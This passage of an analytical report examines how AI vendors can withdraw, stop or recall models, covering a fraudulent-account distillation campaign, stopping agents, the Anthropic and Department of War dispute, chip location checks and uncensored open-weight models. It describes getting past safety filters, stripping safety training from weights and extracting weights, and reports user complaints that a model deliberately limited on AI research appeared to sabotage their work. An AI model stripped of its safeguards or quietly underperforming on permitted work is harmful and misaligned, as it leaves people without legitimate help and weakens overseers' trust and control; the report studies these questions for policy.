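Anthropic's customers lost access to their models within about seven hours of the government's order, whereas in Zittrain's example, EchoStar's customers kept their recording function while the company appealed a court order.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Axios noted that it was still unclear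 which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreigners.

Several of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 were therefore in use by the summer of 2026, including an approved list, a new filter and a fallback model. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch for reports of bypasses around the clock. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others had begun drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

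These measures make a withdrawal quicker and less disruptive. The main reason to avoid one remains, because a company that withdraws a dangerous model on its own can still lose customers to competitors. A government order overcomes the company's reluctance, but if it applies to only one company, competitors can still take the business. In this case the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

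Vendors have been more willing to hold a model back before release, when no customer depends on it yet. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The same month, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

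### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Three Chinese AI companies used Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

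Anthropic said the companies were using the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. It said it was highly confident about who was responsible. But it competes with all three companies, and it used the findings to argue for American limits on chip exports, which it has long supported.

Some of the access came through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic closed.

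24,000 accounts is a tiny escape rate, about 0.02 percent if Claude had 100 million users. But Anthropic could count only the accounts it detected, and a reseller can serve many people through one account. The people using these accounts also had very different aims from ordinary users. As with the trucks, the harm from each escape matters more here than the share of users who escape.

False accounts are a more serious problem for an AI vendor than for SpaceX. A user loses the connection when SpaceX cuts off a fraudulently registered terminal, but a user whose false account Anthropic closes keeps every answer and can go on training a model with them, which is called distillation. The earlier estimate of what a fraudulent account costs per day was based on the benefit ending with the account. With distillation, answers collected in a week can help train a product that lasts for years and that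 the original vendor doesn't control.

Early detection is therefore very valuable. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Anthropic has since tightened identity checks for some types of account. A vendor that knows more about its customers could also cut off a particular group, rather than having to shut out everyone as Anthropic did in June. But honest customers then have to give up some privacy to use the model.

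### Taking an agent apart

A vendor that stops a model doesn't necessarily stop an agent that uses it, because only the model has to be on the vendor's servers. An agent also needs a program to run it, which sends the model a task. The model returns a next step, such as opening a web page, and the program carries out the step with a tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

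| Part of the agent | Where it may be | What happens when the vendor stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's servers | It produces no more steps |
| Program | The user's computer or another company's servers | It keeps running, and may wait, fail or call another model |
| Stored memory | With the program | It remains available to another model |
| Passwords and access permissions | With the user or the program | They stay valid until someone cancels them |
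| Tools and jobs already started | The user's computer or other companies' servers | They can continue without the model |

An agent might manage a shop's online advertising. It starts a campaign that spends $500 an hour, and it checks the results every hour. At 6 p.m. on Friday the vendor stops the model, which removes the campaign's only supervision. The advertising company doesn't know the model has stopped, so it keeps showing the adverts. If nobody at the shop looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the campaign spends another $31,500.

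A sudden stop can also leave work half done, with some of a company's files in the old system and some in the new one. If there is time, it would be safer to let the agent finish or undo its current step and then block it from starting another. The limits on autonomy and tool use that O'Brien and colleagues proposed could help with this. But if the agent is breaking into other people's computers, the vendor should stop the model at once and deal with any unfinished work afterward.

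Stopping an agent completely may require the vendor to stop the model, whoever runs the agent's program to shut it down, and the services the agent was using to cancel its access. A vendor that also hosts the program can do the first two itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the company could stop the model and its browser together. It still couldn't cancel a purchase the agent had made in an outside shop.

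The program also makes it easier to replace the model. A chatbot user has to notice that the chatbot is gone and find another, but an agent's program can send its next request to a different vendor's model within seconds if its owner has set it up to do so. The new model would receive the same memory and passwords, and might have weaker safeguards.

### What users can stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n, although all four can act without supervision. The published counts don't place the remaining six in either group. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use.

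Staufer and colleagues didn't test any of these controls, so a documented stop button might not work well, and an agent might have one that its documents don't mention. They also counted controls for users, so the figures don't show how many of these agents a vendor could stop.

A stop button does little good if nobody is watching the agent. Six of the business agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and complete the whole task without human involvement. Two of the five browser agents give the user no easy way to step in until the task is done. Twelve of the 30 products offer no monitoring of use, or tell users only when they reach a usage limit.

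Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies could in principle interrupt most of them by refusing to answer their requests. But nine of the agents let users choose between models from different vendors, so if only one company refused, many users could switch. The vendors of seven have also published the code of the program that runs the agent, so users can keep and alter that program whatever the vendor does.

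Several companies often share control of a single product. HubSpot supplies the platform for its Breeze agents and uses OpenAI's models, while its customers design the agents and decide when an agent needs approval to act. OpenAI may not know what a particular agent is for, and the customer can't inspect the model. If the agent misbehaves, each company may see only part of the problem.

The websites that agents visit could also stop them. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website verify where they come from. This resembles attestation, but it proves the agent's identity, not that its software is unmodified. If ChatGPT Agent developed a dangerous fault, a bank could use the signature to block it. But six of the other agents identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, so the bank might be unable to block them without also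 blocking its human customers.

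## AI models installed on a customer's own systems

When a vendor cuts off a hosted model, the customer has to find another. A customer with an installed model may avoid this, because the model runs on the customer's own computers and the vendor may have no way to stop it. Installed models suit organisations that can't send their work to someone else's servers, such as a military command with a classified network.

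The best public evidence of how much control the vendor keeps comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The department feared that Anthropic could alter or stop Claude, and two courts considered whether it could.

### Claude on classified systems

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplied it through partner companies on terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally declared the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from the department's supply chain.

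Hegseth relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's head of public-sector work described the arrangement in a declaration to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provides the model and cannot access, alter or shut it down afterwards. It also cannot see what the department asks Claude. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic had no technical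 means of enforcing even the two bans, which were only contract terms.

Anthropic can't patch an installed Claude model the way it might patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud company and the department each test the new model before it is approved for use.

| | Copy already installed | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing users' requests | Anthropic cannot | Anthropic cannot |
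| Changing the model's behaviour | Anthropic cannot | Anthropic can, through training |
| Keeping the model out of use | The department can | The department can reject it, and Anthropic can decline to supply it |

This account came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it. But the department controls the systems and had a strong reason to contradict the company, and it offered the California court no evidence that Anthropic could reach a running copy. On 17 March Michael told that court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation. A week later, the only risk he wrote about was from new versions. The department eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

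### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had acted under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions made under the 2018 act.

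On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It also told both sides to explain "whether, and if so how" Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering the models or their updates. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

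The California court ruled first, on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She read that section as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that argues openly about its terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many suppliers of military software could slip an unwanted function into an update.

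On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the department. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a kill switch did not change the result, because Anthropic can change how Claude behaves whenever it trains a replacement, and the majority held that the department could not keep using models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

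The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model could do this without any signal from its vendor. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will refuse them even on a sealed network, so an installed copy still reflects choices its vendor made before delivery.

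Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act dealt with "nefarious actors" who use deception to commit subversive acts, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. She thought the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the next vendor would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Because her dissent was about the meaning of the statute, it largely did not address the majority's point about new versions.

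Both rulings can stand for now. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts disagreed about motive: the appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive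 in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

I think the majority was right about the technology, because a vendor with no control over the running copy can still control the next one. But this is true of every company that trains a model for someone else, so it can't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from the others in its contract dispute and, if Lin is right, in the government's anger at it.

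Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, reasonably argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A customer can accept that all vendors shape their models and still prefer one that has promised not to restrict how it uses them. That preference is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin said the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the first one a security risk.

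### What control of the next version is worth

The customer can refuse a new version, but gives up more by refusing as models improve. A department that kept its 2025 model through 2026 would have missed a year of rapid progress and any safety improvements. A phone owner who stays on old software faces a similar choice, although the old software usually does most of what the new software does.

A vendor can also use training to limit what the next version can do. In November 2026, people using Claude for machine-learning research complained that it was sabotaging their work. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesman replied that the company had limited some research skills when training Fable 5.2, but did not degrade answers about AI research when serving the model. Fable 5.2 is a hosted model, so Anthropic could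 have used a filter on its servers instead. On a customer's own system, the vendor may not control any filter, so training may be the only place to put such a limit.

The customer may also find a deliberate fault hard to detect. The department tests each new Claude model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests should reveal a model that refuses ordinary work, but they are less likely to reveal a slight weakness in one skill, or behaviour that appears only in a situation the testers didn't think of. The same applies to accidental faults, which are more common than deliberate ones.

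If a hosted model turns out to have a serious fault, the vendor can restore the previous version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With an installed model like Claude Gov, the vendor can't see how the model is behaving, so someone first has to report the fault. The vendor then trains a replacement and the customer tests it, and the old copy may keep running in the meantime.

The delay will differ between customers. In a hypothetical case, a vendor sends 100 customers a replacement for the same faulty model on the same day. Sixty approve it after 30 days, thirty after 90 days, and ten never install it.

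| Customers | Days with the fault in the first 180 | Total customer-days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,800 |

Exposure totals 6,300 customer-days out of a possible 18,000, so the replacement removes 65 percent of the possible exposure in the first six months. The ten customers who never install it account for as much exposure as the sixty who install it quickly. If those ten also use the model for the most dangerous work, they could account for most of the harm.

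Before the replacement arrives, customers can stop the model themselves, cut off its access to sensitive tools or go back to an earlier version they have kept. A quick warning from the vendor could therefore achieve much of what a remote switch would. Contracts could require customers to report faults, keep a tested way to stop the model and install safety replacements by a deadline.

But a warning works only if the customer wants to act on it. A hospital whose model gives wrong doses will quickly stop using it, but an organisation that is deliberately misusing its model, or that profits from the fault, may carry on. To stop such a customer, the vendor would need a control that works without the customer's consent. One possibility is activation, where the model runs only with a permission that expires every month unless the vendor renews it. That would also let the vendor stop a model that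 was working well, which the Department of War said it feared from Anthropic.

The dispute suggests that some customers will give up a lot to avoid that kind of dependence, though it is weak evidence if Lin is right that the department's stated fear was a pretext. The department also gave up replacements and fixes by ending the relationship. A customer can keep running its old copy only as long as it is willing to go without them. The department did not plan to keep running its copy, and in March it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

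### Models inside phones and browsers

Most people with an installed model never negotiated for it. Apple builds a small language model into recent iPhones, and Google's Chrome browser can download one called Gemini Nano. These models can do jobs such as summarising text without sending it to a server.

When a model comes built into an operating system or browser, the vendor replaces it through ordinary updates. Apple ties new versions of its model to operating system updates. It tells app developers that each adaptation they train for a special purpose works with only one version of the model, so they have to train a new one when the model changes. Chrome downloads new versions of Gemini Nano automatically and deletes the model if the computer runs short of storage, and few users would notice either change.

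Model updates should therefore reach about the same share of devices as other updates to the same software. About a quarter of recent iPhones still lacked iOS 26 five months after its release, so they would have missed any model safety fix that Apple included only in that version. Updates to Chrome's model should reach a larger share because Chrome normally updates automatically. Unlike the Department of War, phone owners don't test a new model before using it, so fixes take effect sooner but a bad update is more dangerous.

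An update replaces only the copy of the weights on the device. If someone has copied them elsewhere, the vendor can't change or delete that copy, and other people can download it. The harm from one extraction can therefore spread much further than the harm from one modified phone.

The available evidence suggests that weights on ordinary devices are poorly protected. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found that 41 percent of those running machine-learning models on the phone did not protect their models at all. Using fairly simple methods, the researchers also extracted models from 66 percent of the protected apps they tried. If the apps they tried were typical, about 80 percent of all apps with models were exposed (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

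Those were mostly small models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, and the study is several years old. Apple and Google have more expertise than a typical app developer, but users still copied the weights of an early version of Gemini Nano out of Chrome in 2024 and posted them online. That leak probably did little harm, because people could already download other models of similar ability. A leak would matter more if vendors put models capable enough to be dangerous on phones.

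Large models in a customer's data centre can have stronger protection. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. The hardware can keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor, which the customer's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken this kind of protection, and the customer has that access. A bank or government department that extracted the weights would risk losing its contract and being sued, but that might not deter a spy or a dishonest employee.

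### Nvidia's limit on mining

A vendor that can't control the model might get help from the chip's maker, since a large model needs powerful hardware wherever it runs. Hardware locks can last for years, and the Xbox One's lasted more than twelve. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has already tried to restrict one use of a chip without restricting the others.

In early 2021 gamers could hardly find Nvidia's graphics cards, partly because miners were buying them to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people for doing large numbers of calculations. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 card to detect this work and do it at about half speed, while running games normally. Nvidia wanted to please gamers, but it also had a commercial reason to limit mining on the card, because it was launching separate products for miners.

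Nvidia halved the card's mining speed to make it a bad investment for miners. Suppose a card costs $600 and would earn $6 a day after electricity. It pays for itself in 100 days at full speed and in 200 days if its earnings are halved. Miners could still mine at the reduced speed, buy other makers' cards, or use the RTX 3060 for other cryptocurrencies.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia releases the RTX 3060 with the limit |
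| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally publishes software that lifts it |
| May 2021 | Nvidia begins selling more models with a limit, and a revised RTX 3060 |
| August 2021 | Miners recover about 70 percent of full speed |
| May 2022 | Miners recover full speed on most limited cards |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

Nvidia had said that nobody could remove the limit because of a secure check between the card, its firmware and its driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test version of the driver containing internal development code that lifted the limit on some computers. The card accepted this version because it came from Nvidia. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies.

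The revised card fixed the mistake only for new buyers, because owners of cards Nvidia had already sold could keep the old driver.

The later breaks came from miners and companies that served them. At 70 percent of full speed, the card in the example would pay for itself in about 143 days, so the partial break had already removed much of the deterrent. No reliable count exists of how many people used either break. The adoption rate was probably much higher than for homebrew on the Wii, because a miner with a hundred cards could earn more from all of them by installing one program.

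It is hard to say whether the limit helped more gamers get cards. Cards stayed scarce and expensive throughout 2021, but they might have been scarcer without it. Prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable and supply improved. The limit held at least partly for about 14 of the 19 months between the card's launch and the end of Ethereum mining. That isn't a bad result for a temporary shortage, but a government trying to restrict AI chips for a decade would need something much stronger.

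Another danger is that a company that can unlock millions of chips has secrets worth stealing. In February 2022 hackers stole data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the mining limit. The data included certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look genuine. The hackers may have been going to steal the data anyway, and added the demand mainly because it was popular.

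### Kill switches and location checks

American officials worry more about smugglers who take advanced AI chips to China despite export controls than about miners. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department six months after passage to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The government would also study whether to require further security features.

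The idea alarmed Chinese buyers as well as smugglers. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, contained a back door. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded publicly on 5 August that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He contrasted such switches with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

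Nvidia's security argument is a good one, even though the company had a great deal of Chinese business to protect. The theft of its certificates showed that it can't guarantee its secrets will stay secret. If one key could disable every AI chip in the world's data centres, stealing it would be worth enormous effort, and a mistake with it could do more damage than CrowdStrike's faulty update. The argument is much weaker against a check that only reports where a chip is.

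Nvidia has developed such a check itself. In December 2025 it described optional, customer-installed software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and can estimate a chip's location. Nvidia said the software only reports information and cannot control the chips.

The estimate relies on how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

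*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the secret key the chip uses to sign replies. A slow reply proves very little, because the network might be busy. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is near an approved site than at finding a missing one.

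Optional software will mostly report on honest customers, since a smuggler has no reason to install it. It becomes more useful if a seller or a government makes regular reports a condition of sale. An inspector could then visit the site of a chip that stopped reporting. Like Ukraine's register of Starlink terminals, required reporting would give investigators leads, even though some people would find ways to cheat.

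A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is running. A company in China could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the check would correctly place them in Malaysia. If a model installed on one of those chips developed a dangerous fault, the check could show the authorities which building the chip was in, but someone there would still have to switch the model off.

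## AI models whose weights anyone can download

The vendor of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy or how they use it, whereas a vendor that installs a model on a customer's system at least knows who has it.

### Why the vendor's controls no longer work

Weights are just files. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one takes up less than 14 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

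The vendor cannot control updates, because users choose the program that runs the model and can change the model too. The vendor can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it.

Activation fails because the model runs without the vendor's permission. Some vendors make people accept terms or request access before downloading, but the downloaded file and any copies work without the vendor. Tethering fails because the user's own computer produces the answers. Remote disabling also fails because the vendor has neither update control nor tethering.

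Before publishing a model, vendors usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. This safety training is part of the weights, so people who have the weights can remove it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could do this "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

Some control passes to whoever runs the model. A company that offers an open-weight model on its own servers can filter answers and close accounts, much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. OpenAI told businesses using gpt-oss that they might need to add such safeguards themselves, but someone running the model at home can leave them out.

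Every downloaded copy is outside the vendor's control from the first day, so the escape rate is 100 percent by definition. More useful questions are whether a vendor can still get a model out of circulation and how many copies have lost their safety training.

### Meta's leaked LLaMA

Meta announced the first LLaMA, a large language model, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone leaked them through a file-sharing network.

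Within three days Meta asked Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, to remove copies, which it did. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, or project pages, because other users had made copies of the program. Removing them made the weights harder to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

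No one has reliably counted how many people used the leaked model, so we can't tell whether the notices reduced its use. Within five months, in July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses. Most people then had little reason to look for the leaked version.

### Microsoft's WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The team, WizardLM, apologised on Hugging Face for accidentally skipping a required test for toxic output and promised to release the model again after completing the test.

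By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One copy of the largest version, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, dates from 16 April. Microsoft had published that version under a licence that let anyone redistribute it. OctoAI, a company that hosted models for developers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers, and it ran its own toxicity test.

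More than two years later, in July 2026, the page for alpindale's copy still showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The model was also available through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to companies hosting AI models. It was offered there for 31 months, but according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, no company has offered it there since 18 November 2026. Hosts probably dropped it because few customers still wanted it, since an earlier version of the page ranked it only 240th by weekly use.

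The original was online too briefly to show how much people would have used it if Microsoft hadn't withdrawn it. The skipped test doesn't mean WizardLM-2 was dangerous, but if it had been, Microsoft would have had no better way to recall it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway built the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI and published it in 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that its training data included images of child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel, who wrote the report, called on hosting sites to stop offering such models if they lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images.

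The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Another hosting site still offered the model, along with hundreds of others derived from it. A replacement copy was on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after the removal at the latest. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) gives the original's downloads in its last month, and Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* shows how many people were downloading the copy afterwards:

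| Date | Version | Downloads in a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Original | Over 6 million | IEEE Spectrum |
| January 2025 | Copy | 2.98 million | Hugging Face |
| April 2025 | Copy | 3.77 million | Hugging Face |
| November 2025 | Copy | 2.36 million | Hugging Face |

The copy had about half as many downloads as the original in January and about 40 percent as many in November. The removal may have contributed to this decline, but the table covers only one copy. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of another, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which is identical to Runway's file. Some of the original's 6 million downloads probably came from programs that fetched the model automatically from Runway's page and stopped working when the page disappeared. People were also moving to newer image generators.

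At first it was unclear who could withdraw the model. Hugging Face had received an earlier takedown request from Stability AI and marked the model's ownership as possibly disputed, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the site. Stability AI later dropped the request.

### Why one surviving copy matters

When a vendor recalls phones or cars with dangerous batteries, recovering 90 percent of them removes roughly 90 percent of the danger. But if one copy of a model's weights survives a recall, people can make as many more as they want.

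Suppose 20 copies of a model are on public sites, and the vendor has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one removed. The probability that it gets them all removed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With 50 copies, the probability is about half a percent. Even if the vendor gets them all removed, someone with a private copy can upload it again.

A partial recall can still help by making the model harder to find. A hobbyist may take whatever image generator is easiest to download, but someone who wants that particular model to make illegal images is more likely to keep looking.

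### Counting altered models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted language models on Hugging Face whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026 it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. Most of the copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers. More than a thousand accounts had produced originals, and 61 percent of those accounts had published only one. But three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies.

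Producing an altered model has also become easier. About 89 new original altered models appeared each month until November 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after the release of a tool that automated the alteration.

An earlier study found far more. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They used a broader definition:

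| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 3,471 | 11,598 |
| What counts | Models that someone deliberately altered to remove safeguards | Any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had safety training |
| Compressed copies | Counted separately | Included |
| Models made by merging others | Counted separately | Included |
| Check on the results | None by people | 84 models chosen at random, all uncensored |

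Adding 10a Labs' 8,164 copies and 547 merged models to its originals gives a total of 12,182, close to the earlier study's figure. The match is partly coincidence, because the two studies cover different periods and only the earlier one includes models that never had safeguards. One of those models had more than 19 million downloads.

Lin and colleagues probably included few of their 11,598 models by mistake. All 84 models in a random sample were correctly included, so the true error rate is probably below 3.5 percent, or about 400 models. The check doesn't show how many uncensored models they missed. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its results and didn't measure how often that model was wrong.

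10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. It rated 411 of them (25 percent) explicitly malicious, because their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and called the rest ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent of all the applications.

### Why downloads don't measure users or harm

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. A program that downloads a model every night to run a test adds 30 downloads a month, perhaps without anyone reading the model's answers. A website, however, can serve thousands of people from one download. One service that Lin and colleagues describe reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

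*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most downloaded of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face was a filter that detects explicit images. It is probably part of many websites' moderation systems, and few people would choose to download it themselves.

Repository counts have a different weakness. Ten compressed copies of one model count as ten repositories but give people no new abilities, and many altered models may have hardly any users.

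The two counts show that removing safety training is common and that anyone who wants an altered model can easily get one. They don't measure harm. A writer may want a model that will describe a murder, and a security tester may want one that will discuss an attack. As with other products that escape vendor control, a small number of users can cause most of the harm, and the counts don't identify those users.

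### Hosting sites and licences

After a model is released, hosting sites have the most direct influence over its distribution, because most people download models from a few large sites. Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in August 2026, can remove a model within minutes. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only when users reported them.

Convenience seems to matter a lot. In 10a Labs' data, new applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the rise in new models, as a service that installs models with a single command became popular. Instructions for 43 percent of the applications mentioned that service, and only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A host that removed altered models could therefore deter casual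 users and developers who want easy installation.

Acting against the three busiest accounts is less efficient than it looks. One of them had repackaged more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary. Another, responsible for 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that the account's models survive in copies elsewhere.

Models also move between sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. After a hosting site banned models that imitate real people, users put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, found that the site with the highest average downloads was an archive. Some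 makers of these models, like vendors, have trouble with unauthorised copying, and four of them put distinctive phrases in their models' descriptions to trace the copies.

Licences are weaker still. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. Lin and colleagues found that people were breaking the licence of at least a quarter of the uncensored models behind the web applications they studied. Laufer and colleagues found that people who adapt a model often publish their version under a more permissive licence than the original, sometimes against the original's terms. Someone running a model anonymously has little reason to follow a licence, unlike a large company with lawyers.

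### Decisions before release

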